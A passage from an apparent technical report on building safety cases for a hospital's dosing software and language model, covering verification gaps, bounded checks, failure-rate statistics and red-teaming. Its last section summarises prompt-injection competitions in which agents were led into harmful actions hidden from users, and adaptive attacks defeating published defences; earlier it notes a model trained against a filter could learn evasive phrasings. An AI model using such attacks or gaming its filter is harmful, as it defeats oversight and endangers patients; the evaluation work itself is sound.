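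Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. They prove that no program can decide, for every definition of the form "the smallest number such that...", whether the number exists. This limits a translator that must give a verdict on every text. A translator could instead require a proof that the number exists and refuse to continue without one. It would then be sound but incomplete on this point, like the verifiers for neural networks, because it would reject some good definitions.

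Lean can't detect some translation errors. If a translator replaces "there are infinitely many odd numbers" with "there are infinitely many primes", both sentences are true and Lean will accept a proof of either. To catch the error, someone has to compare the Lean statement with the original.

Two methods can make this comparison easier. In the Zulip Chat Archive, a member of the Lean community proposes putting the statement in its own short file that imports only Mathlib, so that readers know what to check. Another method is to check whether two formal versions are equivalent, which *LeanSide* (2026) lists among several measures of faithfulness. The hospital could have two people write the order claim separately and then ask for a proof that each version implies the other. This would expose the subtraction error unless both people had made it, but it would not help if both had misunderstood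 the pharmacist.

### Faults outside the proof

Early in 2026, Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used program for compressing data, in Lean and proved properties of the new version, called lean-zip. The main theorem, as de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, presents it, is that for any data smaller than one gigabyte,

decompress(compress(data)) = data.

De Moura argues in the same essay that a program can be tailored to pass a set of tests, while a proof "cannot be gamed" because it covers every input. That is true of the theorem as written, but a program can also be tailored to satisfy a weak theorem. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy this theorem without compressing anything. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, so it doesn't apply to a file from an attacker. Lean-zip has other theorems about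 its compression format, but none about the part that opens archives.

Gopinathan, who later reduced the Collatz disproof to a short proof of False, tested lean-zip in April by fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the results. Gopinathan first removed all theorems and documentation from the code so that Claude, which ran the experiment, would not give up because the program was verified. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers made 105.8 million runs. They found no memory errors in the verified code and two faults outside it.

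The first was in Lean's runtime, which reserved n + 24 bytes of memory to read n bytes. A crafted 156-byte archive could list the size of its contents as 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. Adding 24 made the total wrap round to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and might then write far more data than fit. This bug affected every Lean program that read files in this way. Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.29.1 (2026), and the same request now ends in an out-of-memory error.

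The second fault was in the archive parser, which nobody had verified. The parser used the content size listed in an archive without checking it, so a tiny file could make the program run out of memory and crash.

The clean result for the verified code is encouraging, but it is only partly due to the proofs. Lean's design rules out many memory errors in any program, and the unverified parser didn't corrupt memory either. The fuzzers checked for crashes and memory errors, not for data that came back changed, so they hardly tested the main theorem.

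Researchers had seen this pattern before. The CompCert compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and it has a proof that the translation preserves what the source code does. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and looked for differences in the output. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs.

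CompCert had six errors that silently produced wrong code, all in a part without a proof. One made a comparison return 0 when it should have returned 1. Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. A later tool caught both. Six years of processor time spent on testing found no wrong-code errors in the verified part, although the other compilers had many errors in the corresponding part.

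Regehr, one of the researchers, later tested two newer versions of CompCert on a million random programs each and found no faults. The two rounds of testing found only one fault in GCC, an ordinary unverified compiler. Random tests of that size could no longer distinguish the two compilers, so the argument for CompCert had to rest on its proof.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. Eleven were in or around the thin layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk, and nine of these made servers crash or hang. In more than eight months of searching, the researchers found no errors in the verified protocols, the rules the servers follow to reach agreement.

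| System | In the verified logic | In surrounding code and runtime | In the specification | In the verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, 2011 | No wrong-code errors | 6 wrong-code errors | 2 | None reported |
| Three distributed systems, 2017 | No protocol errors | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| lean-zip, 2026 | No memory errors | 2 | Not examined | None reported |

A proof can cover less than a reader expects. One of the eleven bugs was a crash in a function that a tool had generated from verified code. The function ran out of memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof covered the function's results but not its memory use.

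One of the tool bugs was in a script that ran the verifier on each file and read its output. The script stopped reading before the line that reported a crash, so if the prover crashed, the script passed the program whether or not it was correct.

The most instructive bug for the hospital was in the specification of the IronFleet system. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and IronFleet had code to ignore the second copy. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this code by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification because the specification did not require duplicates to be ignored. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew this and did not consider it part of the property they had set out to prove. That would not have helped a user who expected the proof to cover duplicate messages.

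The order claim has the same gap. If the network delivers the same 6-milligram order twice, the patient may receive 12 milligrams. Each dose is below 10 milligrams, so the program satisfies the claim, and even a perfect proof of the claim would not prevent the overdose.

Fonseca and colleagues recommend two ways to find such gaps. One is to break the program and run the verifier again. Their tool disabled random pieces of IronFleet's code and needed between 18 and about 8,000 attempts on average, depending on the function, to find a harmful change that still verified. The other is to try to prove that the specification allows bad behavior. They combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single request could move the counter to any value. The hospital could ask for a proof that some permitted sequence of events gives a patient 12 milligrams in an hour.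 Ideally, someone who did not write the specification should attempt the proof.

### Which safety properties can be specified

Adding a condition about duplicates fixes the order claim, because everyone agrees what a duplicate is. There is no such fix for many properties people want from AI systems. De Moura notes that a specification for a medical device or an AI safety monitor "encodes values, not just logic."

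The dose limit is near the end of the range where rules can be stated exactly. The network outputs a number, a pharmacist has set the limit, and comparing the two settles each case. Rules for the ordinary software around a model can often be stated exactly too. For example, a developer can specify that an agent never writes outside one folder, or that no action runs before a monitor has approved it.

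Privacy is further along because researchers have a precise substitute for the vague everyday idea, called differential privacy. An analysis satisfies the basic version if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any set of results by no more than a chosen factor. A 2026 presentation by Lean describes SampCert, a project with more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof about programs that add the random noise differential privacy requires. The definition has become a standard, but it does not cover everything people mean by privacy. An analysis can satisfy it and still reveal that smokers on the ward tend to have a certain disease, from which a visitor could infer something about a patient who smokes.

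"Gives no harmful advice" is one of the hardest properties to define formally, because whether text is harmful depends on who reads it and what they do next. "The limit is 10 milligrams, but some doctors go higher" may be a fair answer to a pharmacist and a dangerous one to a tired student. Two experts could disagree about it even if they had all the facts. Nobody has a definition of harmful advice that settles every case in advance, which a theorem would require.

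A developer who wants a theorem must therefore replace the property with something measurable. The table gives the cost in four cases:

| What people want | What a developer could try to prove | What the replacement leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The network never proposes too high a dose | The output is at most 10 for every input in the range | Patients for whom 10 milligrams is already too much |
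| The assistant reveals nothing about a patient | Its training satisfies differential privacy | Facts that follow from patterns in the group |
| Harmless changes to an image do not change the label | The label stays the same if each pixel changes by at most a fixed amount | Rotation, glare, dirt on the lens |
| The assistant gives no harmful advice | Staff receive only answers that a filter scores below 0.5 for danger | Dangerous answers with a low score |

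The last proof would be easy, since an ordinary program can withhold every answer with a higher score. The hard part is making the filter accurate. A filter that looks for numbers above 10 followed by "mg" will miss "fifteen milligrams", "0.015 grams" and "two of the 8-milligram tablets". It will also block "never give 15 mg", which is good advice. A trained classifier will handle variations in wording better, but its score is still a prediction of what experts would call dangerous.

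The replacement can also become a worse guide to safety when a developer trains the model to satisfy it. Suppose one in 2,000 of the language model's unfiltered answers is dangerous and the filter misses 1% of these. A dangerous answer then gets through once in every 200,000 answers, which satisfies the advice claim. Now suppose the developer trains the model further and rewards answers that pass the filter. The model may become safer, or it may learn phrasings that the filter misses. If dangerous answers stay as common but the filter now misses 10% of them, the rate rises to one in 20,000 and the advice claim is false, even though the theorem about the filter still holds.

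### Writing the gap as a side-claim

The separation that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, between what someone measured and what it means, gives the developer a place to record all this. The safety case should first state the theorem in plain words, without improving on it. For the order claim, this might be: "For every sequence of orders given to the Lean program, no dose in its output exceeds 10." The step to the order claim then needs side-claims, each with its own evidence:

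- **Meaning.** An output of 10 means 10 milligrams to the pharmacy, and every dose the pharmacy receives from the program appears in that output. A pharmacist and someone who reads Lean go through the statement together, and the developer breaks the program on purpose to confirm that the proof then fails.
- **Surroundings.** The code that carries orders in and doses out does not alter, merge or repeat them. Tests with duplicated, incomplete and oversized messages support this, as they did for the distributed systems.
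- **Translation to the ward.** The program running on the ward behaves as the Lean program does. This depends on the compiler, the runtime and the computer.

To protect against a double dose, the developer has to add a new claim about the total dose each patient receives. A side-claim isn't enough, because the order claim doesn't cover double doses.

For the advice claim, the theorem is that staff receive only answers with a score below 0.5. Two side-claims connect this to the rate at which dangerous answers reach staff: fewer than one in 1,000 unfiltered answers to staff are dangerous, and the filter misses at most 1% of the dangerous ones. If both are true, fewer than one in 100,000 answers are dangerous and reach staff. Neither figure comes from a proof, so the developer has to estimate both from questions like those that staff on these wards ask, using a written definition of "dangerous"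 that the hospital's chief pharmacist has approved. Both estimates stop being valid when the model, the filter or the questions change.

Suppose a nurse then reports that the assistant recommended two of the 8-milligram tablets and that the filter had scored the answer 0.2. The theorem still holds. One miss doesn't refute a side-claim that allows for a 1% miss rate, but it gives the developer a reason to measure the rate again, starting with answers that give doses in tablets instead of milligrams.

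## Bounded checks and deliberately unsound program analysis

A proof of the order claim has to cover messages of every length. If nobody can produce such a proof, the developer can still check all messages up to a chosen length with little human help, usually by bounded model checking.

### How a bounded model checker works

Suppose the developer wrote the order program in C. It copies each message, one character (one byte) at a time, into a space of 16 bytes in memory. The next byte in memory happens to hold the dose limit. In outline:

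```
limit = 10
i = 0
while i < length of message:
    space[i] = message[i]
    i = i + 1
dose = the number in the message
if dose <= limit: pass the dose on
```

The programmer forgot to check the message's length. The message "dose: 14 mg, iv" has 15 characters, and the program correctly rejects it. The message "dose: 14 mg, oral" has 17, so its last letter overwrites the dose limit. Computers store the letter "l" as 108, so the limit is now 108 and the program passes on the 14 mg dose.

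With a bound of 16, a bounded model checker such as CBMC proceeds as follows:

1. It replaces the loop with 16 copies of the loop's body, each inside an "if" that tests whether any of the message is left. Diffblue's *CProver manual* shows the same step with five copies.
2. It turns the program into equations. Every assignment gets a new variable, so "i = i + 1" becomes i<sub>1</sub> = i<sub>0</sub> + 1, then i<sub>2</sub> = i<sub>1</sub> + 1, and so on.
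3. Like other solver-based verifiers, it adds the condition that the program passes on a dose above 10 and asks a solver for a message that fits. If there is none, the property holds for every run of the unrolled program.

The solver finds no solution among the roughly 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> messages of up to 16 bytes, which it rules out together without trying them one by one. That answer is right unless the solver has a bug. The program is safe for every message of up to 16 bytes and unsafe at 17 bytes.

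The check leaves out any run that needs a 17th pass through the loop. A Purdue University lecture describes the usual routine as raising the bound and trying again, and calls the method great for refuting properties. Raising the bound to 17 would expose the overflow, but the developer can't learn that from the result for 16.

### When a bounded result is a full proof

CBMC can add an unwinding assertion after the last copy of the loop body, which states that the loop has finished. For the order program, the solver would find a violation of this assertion, because any 17-byte message needs another pass. The violation would show that the bound was too small, but it wouldn't refute the order claim. If the assertion holds, no run goes past the bound, and the bounded check is a full proof. The assertion is optional in the version that Diffblue documents, so the safety case should record whether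 the developer switched it on.

When an unwinding assertion fails, the developer can tell the tool to assume that the input fits within the bound. *Simple proofs*, a tutorial for CBMC, does this for a program with an array of unknown size, which it restricts to 10 elements. The check can then pass, but only because the assumption excludes larger arrays. It is safer to add a line to the order program that rejects any message over 16 bytes. The loop then never runs a 17th time, so the assertion holds without an assumption, and the overflow is gone. *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool that applies CBMC to Rust programs, warns that an impossible assumption makes any proof succeed. Reviewers therefore have to read the assumptions as carefully as the code.

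Some loops have a natural limit on their number of passes, but checking up to that limit takes too long to be practical. Delmas and colleagues give an example from Firecracker, which runs virtual machines for Amazon's cloud services. One of its functions finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by Euclid's method, which repeatedly divides one number by the other and keeps the remainder. For 64-bit numbers this takes at most 93 passes, so a bound of 94 would give a full proof, but the check had not finished after an hour.

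They then used a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and that every pass preserves. If a single pass preserves it from any starting point, any number of passes will too, so the tool doesn't need to unroll the loop. This proof took about half a second but established only that the result is positive. The solver couldn't complete the last step of proving that the result divides both numbers, which is the property that matters.

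For the order program, a natural invariant is that i is at most 16 and the limit is still 10. Trying to prove it would expose the fault without unrolling the loop. If i is 16 and a character remains, the next pass overwrites the limit, so the loop doesn't preserve the invariant.

A bounded result is also a full proof if the bound reaches a completeness threshold, a size large enough that if any violation exists, there is one within it. Suppose that between orders the program remembers only which of five modes it is in, such as "ready" or "waiting for a second signature". Take a sequence of seven orders, the last of which causes an overdose. With only five modes, the program must have been in the same mode before at least two of the seven orders. Removing the earlier of those two orders, and any between them, leaves a shorter sequence that ends in the same overdose. Repeating this brings any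 such sequence down to five orders or fewer. Therefore, if a check of all sequences of up to five orders finds no overdose, no sequence of any length causes one.

The threshold depends on all the data the program stores. If the program also keeps a 32-bit count of orders, it has about 21 billion possible states, and the same argument gives a threshold of 21 billion orders. A fault that appears only when the counter overflows would take more than four billion orders to reach. To justify a smaller threshold, the developer needs a separate argument about the program, and if that argument is wrong, the bounded check proves less than the developer thinks.

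Unwinding assertions also work on a large scale. Cook, Delmas and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, generated 16,748 checks for the library's functions and ran them with Kani, counting a check as a failure if its bound was too small. Of these, 11,970 succeeded, and the rest failed because of timeouts, missing models or unsupported features. The successful checks rule out certain memory errors and arithmetic overflows but not, for example, data races, in which two threads interfere with each other's data. Only 295 of the successful checks also tested the function against a written contract. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* adds that bounded checking suits straightforward code, while data structures with many pointers need a method without bounds.

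### The small-scope hypothesis

If the developer has neither a successful unwinding assertion nor a completeness threshold, the case for relying on a bounded check is empirical. It rests on the claim that most faults show up on some small input, which Daniel Jackson, the computer scientist who designed the modelling language Alloy, calls the small-scope hypothesis.

Andoni, Daniliuc and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the "Small Scope Hypothesis"* (2003). They made small changes to the code of data structures, including some from Java's standard library, and ran each version on every input with up to a few objects. This caught most of the faulty versions. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan and colleagues examined 198 user-reported failures in five distributed systems, which often run on very large numbers of servers, and found that three servers or fewer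 were enough to reproduce 98% of the failures.

Both results fit the hypothesis, but they measure size differently, and a fault can be small by one measure and large by another. The archive that broke Lean's runtime was only 156 bytes long, although it contained a number close to 2<sup>64</sup>. An exhaustive check of archives up to that length would have covered it. The crash in the distributed system, which happened when one server fell 500,000 requests behind, required few servers but a very long run.

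Programmers tend to choose round sizes such as 16, 64 and 256, and faults often appear just past them, as the overflow in the order program did. A bound of exactly 16 is therefore one of the worst choices. The developer should set the bound above every size limit in the code, if the solver can still complete the check.

The hypothesis is about accidental faults. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 order programs contain a fault, and that 95 of those faults show up within 16 bytes. The check removes those 95 programs, leaving 905, of which five are faulty, so the chance of a fault falls from 10% to about 0.6%. If someone who knew the bound had planted the faults, all 100 would need at least 17 bytes to show up, every program would pass, and the chance of a fault would still be 10%.

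An AI system that writes the program could produce the same result without intending to deceive, if its training rewarded whatever passed the check. Outside attackers don't choose where the fault is, but they can choose what to send, and a message that no nurse would type is one of the first things they will try.

### Proofs with a very high bound

Some bounds are so high that they hardly matter. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, so they already had fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed generated data to a library. Claude turned 239 of these tests into theorems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details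 Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each theorem states that the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes.

Rocq's kernel checked the proofs, which run to 180 million lines according to the headline of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program with 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Unrolling a loop that reads 64 million bytes would take far more, so the proofs can't have come from unrolling loops and presumably rely on invariants. The bound is part of the theorem and doesn't depend on where a search stopped.

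The size of the input is only one of the limits on these results:

| What the proofs cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| Inputs under 64 megabytes | Larger inputs |
| 239 test programs | Library functions that those programs never call |
| Programs with a single thread and all their code in one file | Programs that run several threads or load libraries while running |
| RISC-V machine code, a model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory | Versions for other processors, mistakes in the model, faulty hardware |

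OpenNET reports that the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including logic errors and a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. This weakens clean fuzzing records as evidence, because OSS-Fuzz tests its libraries continuously. Claude also wrote patches, so some of the theorems are about repaired code. A hospital that installs an older version of such a library has no proof for that version and may well have the bug. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the specifications of programs that Claude could not prove correct.

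Two other results from the project concern correct behaviour and not only crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for its data format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of how Python behaves. The researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the interpreter and CPython, the standard version of Python. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases. The proof shows that the interpreter matches the description, but the evidence that the description matches CPython comes from these test programs.

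A hospital that uses one of these libraries to read orders can easily deal with the 64-megabyte bound, because no genuine order is anywhere near that size and one line of code can reject anything larger. The hospital would have more trouble with the third row of the table if its order program runs several threads at once.

### Analysers that are unsound by choice

A bounded check leaves out large inputs. Static analysers, which examine a program without running it, more often leave out features of the programming language. *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems* (Xie, Naik and colleagues) defines a bug finder as sound if it can detect every error of a certain class. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015) that they knew of no realistic whole-program analysis tool that met this standard, and they described the omissions as deliberate choices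 by the tools' developers. Published soundness proofs don't contradict this, because they usually cover only a limited version of the language, as Smaragdakis, one of the 2015 paper's signatories, points out in a lecture.

Suppose the hospital's order program is in JavaScript and each ward can store its own adjustments as text, which the program runs as code using eval. Because the text could do anything, including raise the dose limit, a sound analyser would warn of an overdose whatever the wards had stored. A practical analyser may instead ignore the effects of eval, so it finds that the limit is always 10 and reports no problem. If one ward's text is "limit = 20", the practical analyser has missed a real fault.

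Livshits and colleagues call an analyser "soundy" if it handles most of the language soundly and leaves out only specific features that experts know about. They defend such tools because handling every feature soundly would produce too many false warnings, and many uses can tolerate a missed error. For example, a code editor that suggests the wrong function name does little harm. But they want developers to state what their tools leave out and to measure how much the omissions matter. They criticise the claim that an analysis is sound apart from features X and Y when nearly every real program uses X and Y.

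### Whether documenting an omission helps

Documenting what an analyser ignores gives reviewers a defeater they can investigate. A reviewer who reads in the manual that the analyser ignores eval knows to search the order program for it. If the program never uses eval, the omission did no harm. If it does, the developer can replace the wards' text with a table of numbers and run the analyser again.

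*An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer* (Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, 2015) supports this. The researchers listed the unsound assumptions in Clousot, an analyser for Microsoft's .NET platform, and added code to six open-source projects to detect when a run broke one of them. Clousot had analysed a third of the methods (the programs' individual functions) soundly. Test runs broke an assumption in 2% to 26% of the rest. The researchers inspected these methods by hand and found no error that Clousot had missed because of a broken assumption. They could make this check only because they had a list of the assumptions.

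A study of 31 Java programs is less encouraging. In *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice* (2020), Sui, Dietrich and colleagues ran tests on the programs and compared the calls made between parts of the code with those that static analysers had predicted. The median recall was 88%, so in a typical case the analysers missed about 12% of the calls recorded in the tests. Special support for dynamic features raised the figure to about 94%, but made the analysis much slower.

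The causes of the gaps matter more for a safety case than their size. Java papers usually mention that they omit reflection, which lets a program choose what to call while it runs. According to Livshits and colleagues, the same papers ignore native code, meaning parts written in another language, without saying so. Sui and colleagues found that most of the gaps came from native code and calls made by Java's own runtime, not from reflective calls. A reviewer who checked a program only for reflection would have missed most of the gaps.

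Documenting an analyser's omissions therefore makes its results better evidence, but only if the list is nearly complete and someone checks the program against it. If nobody looks for eval in the order program, the manual's warning adds nothing to the safety case. A saboteur could also use the list to choose where to hide a fault, though anyone with a copy of the analyser could find such places by trial and error. The best protection is to ban the listed features from the program, which an automatic search can enforce.

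### How to word a bounded claim

The manual page Debian's *cbmc* describes a successful check as a proof that an assertion "cannot be violated within a given number of loop iterations". A safety case should keep this limit and express it in terms that a pharmacist can follow. For the original order program, the claim would be:

"For every message of at most 16 bytes, the program never passes on a dose above 10 milligrams."

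The bounded check proves this outright, subject to the usual doubts about the solver and the deployed program. Longer messages are no reason to trust it less, since it doesn't mention them. But the order claim covers all messages, so the safety case also needs a second claim, that no message longer than 16 bytes leads to a dose above the limit. That claim needs evidence of its own:

| Evidence about longer messages | What it adds |
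|---|---|
| The program rejects them, and the unwinding assertion holds | A full proof of the order claim |
| A loop invariant or a completeness threshold | A full proof, if the invariant or threshold is correct |
| Fuzzing with longer messages | Inductive support, mainly for messages like those tried |
| The small-scope hypothesis | Inductive support against accidental faults, and none against planted ones |

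"Formally verified up to 16 bytes and therefore very likely safe" combines two claims, and a reader may think the second is as certain as the first. A developer can separate claims in the same way when an analyser has a documented omission. The developer can write that the analyser found no way for a dose above 10 milligrams to reach the pharmacy, assuming that the program never uses eval. The developer can then claim separately that the program never uses eval, and give a search of the code as evidence.

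The claim about longer messages is false for the original order program. A developer who had to support that claim separately would probably start by trying a few longer messages, and "dose: 14 mg, oral" alone would expose the fault.

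## Red-teaming and random testing

Unlike the order claim, the advice claim allows a few failures, as long as fewer than one in 100,000 of the language model's answers are dangerous. Language models are too large for verifiers, so the hospital has to get its evidence from tests.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fraction p of the model's answers are dangerous, and the developer tries n questions chosen at random. Each answer is safe with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all n are safe is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The developer looks for the failure rate at which such a clean run would have a probability of only 5%:

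(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three: n independent trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 95% is a property of the method. If the true rate were 3/n or higher, at most about one in 20 runs of n trials would have no failures.

| Answers tested, none dangerous | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows at a million queries a day |
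|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

Ten thousand clean answers sound impressive, but the bound they give is 30 times too weak for the advice claim, which needs 300,000.

A model that barely satisfies the claim will usually fail this test. If one in 200,000 of its answers is dangerous, which is twice as good as the claim requires, the chance of a clean run of 300,000 is 22%. At one in a million, the chance is 74%. A single dangerous answer raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need about 474,000 answers in total, with no second failure. The developer has to decide before the test starts whether to extend it after a failure, and by how much, because testing until the bound is low enough would too often pass a model that doesn't meet the claim.

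### What the rule assumes

The rule requires that the questions be independent, that they resemble the ones staff will ask, and that there be a reliable way to tell dangerous answers from safe ones. The results can look normal even when any of these conditions isn't met.

Few hospitals have 300,000 real questions about one drug, so the developer might have another language model reword 300 questions 1,000 times each. If the danger of an answer hardly depends on how the question is worded, the test amounts to about 300 trials, and the bound is one in 100.

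The test questions must also come in the same proportions as on the ward. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability can differ greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to predict it for one environment from tests in another. Suppose 2% of staff questions are about converting doses into tablets, and the model answers one in 1,000 of these dangerously. These questions alone would produce two dangerous answers in every 100,000 questions, double the permitted rate. If the test included no questions of this kind, it would never find those errors, however long it ran.

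If the judge misses half of the dangerous answers, the bound doubles to 6/n. It would be worse for the developer to use the ward's own filter as the judge, because the safeguard and the test would then have a common-cause failure. Staff receive only answers that have passed this filter, so a judge that applies it again with the same threshold will never find a failure.

### Limits at very low failure rates

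In 1993, two papers explained why testing cannot establish the low failure rates required of the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or over 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 such computers at once would still take 114 years on average to produce one failure, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

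Littlewood and Strigini argued that an observer with no prior knowledge who watches a program run for t hours without a failure should give it a one-half chance of surviving another t hours. This observer would have to watch a billion hours of failure-free operation before giving the program even odds of surviving a billion more. Prior evidence can shorten the wait, but only if it is very strong. An observer who concludes after 1,000 hours of testing that the program will probably run for a million hours without failure must almost have believed this before the test.

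Fixing faults during testing improves reliability less and less. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Programmers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so those that remain cause failures only rarely. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would show that it hasn't. Likewise, if the developer retrains the hospital's language model after a dangerous answer, the earlier safe answers came from a different model, so the developer has to start counting safe answers from zero again.

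According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC 61508 standard for safety-related electronics highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

Testing can run much faster than use when a system receives inputs rarely. A flight computer handles about ten inputs a second, so a test can't run much faster than the flight. If a system instead received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time in Butler and Finelli's calculation would fall from 1.14 million years to 16 days. They dismissed this case as irrelevant to real-time software, but the hospital's language model resembles it. If staff ask 500 questions a day, 300,000 questions represent 600 days of use, and a developer with enough computers could run them in hours.

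Judging the answers takes the most time. A pharmacist who spent 30 seconds on each would need 2,500 hours. A program could select suspicious answers for the pharmacist, but the developer would then have to measure how many dangerous ones it misses. Random testing can therefore support the advice claim with a considerable but manageable amount of work. If a failure must happen less than once in a billion uses, the developer would need three billion answers without a failure, and so has to look for indirect estimates instead.

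### Why red-teaming gives no failure rate

Red-team members try attacks they expect to work, study the replies and adjust their next attempt. Their attempts therefore depend on one another and don't resemble ordinary questions. If 10,000 independent random tests produced no failures, we could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 3 in 10,000, but 10,000 unsuccessful attacks don't support that bound for any rate. The model may fail much less often than that in ordinary use, or the red team may have kept trying one ineffective attack.

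A red team can provide failures that others can examine and a record of the effort it took to find them. Both are clear in the large public competitions.

In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make 22 language models break their rules. The models acted as agents, meaning they could use tools such as a simulated shop or database. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports roughly 1.8 million attempts and over 62,000 successes. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of forbidden behaviour the organisers chose.

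About 3.4% of all attempts succeeded, but the organisers' measure, successes per user session, averaged 12.7%. That average was 5.7% when participants addressed the model directly and 27.1% when they used indirect prompt injection, which places the attacker's instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. None of these figures is the models' failure rate, and a safety case that quoted one without its denominator would be misleading.

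In a later competition on indirect prompt injection, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all cases, also keep the agent's final reply from revealing this to the user. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

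Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating these percentages as measures of security in real use. Participants divided their effort unevenly, and they could see the whole conversation and the exact action they had to bring about, which a real attacker usually can't. The averages also hide a lot of variation. Nobody broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 main scenarios, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37. For a safety case, a list of the scenarios in which the model failed is more useful than the average, because the developer can act on it.

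For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. In Littlewood and Strigini's data, failures became rarer because programmers removed the faults as they appeared. In the competition, the models stayed the same, and participants could reuse whatever had worked. The steady rise shows that participants had not run out of successful attacks when the competition ended.

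A successful attack can also be hard to reproduce. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same model, some of the attacks failed, since a language model can answer the same message differently each time. One run is enough to confirm a failure of the dose network, but to confirm a dangerous answer from a language model, the hospital would have to keep the full record of it and repeat the question several times. For the same reason, one safe answer to a question doesn't show that the next answer will be safe.

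Developers also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each failure they report. Bounties produce confirmed failures, but developers often don't know how much effort went into the search, because people who find nothing have no reason to say how long they tried. An unclaimed reward might mean that 500 experts failed or that nobody was interested. A developer who wants to cite an unclaimed reward as evidence should at least log how many people took part and how many attempts they made.

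### Stronger attacks on published defences

Researchers have often tested a defence by running a fixed list of old attacks against it and reporting that few succeeded. An adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and changes the attack to suit it, succeeds much more often.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the kind of automated search they thought most likely to work and gave it a lot of computing power. They also ran a contest with over 500 human participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and they checked every success by hand in case the scoring program had wrongly counted a failed attack.

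Others have found the same pattern. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li et al., 2024) compared automated attacks, which sent a single message, with human testers, who could hold a longer conversation with the model. *STACK* describes a set of filters around a language model that completely stopped three kinds of attack on one collection of dangerous requests. The filters' developers then designed a stronger attack that got past them.

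| What the researchers attacked | Success rate with weaker attacks | Success rate with stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Two defences that Nasr and colleagues re-tested on a standard set of agent tasks | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| The defences that Li et al. tested | Single digits | Over 70% |
| The filters in *STACK* | 0% | 71% |

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) also cites a study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks defeated all eight defences, with success rates above 50%. The paper adds that a detector scoring 10% better on a fixed set of attacks is typically not measurably harder for an adaptive attacker to evade.

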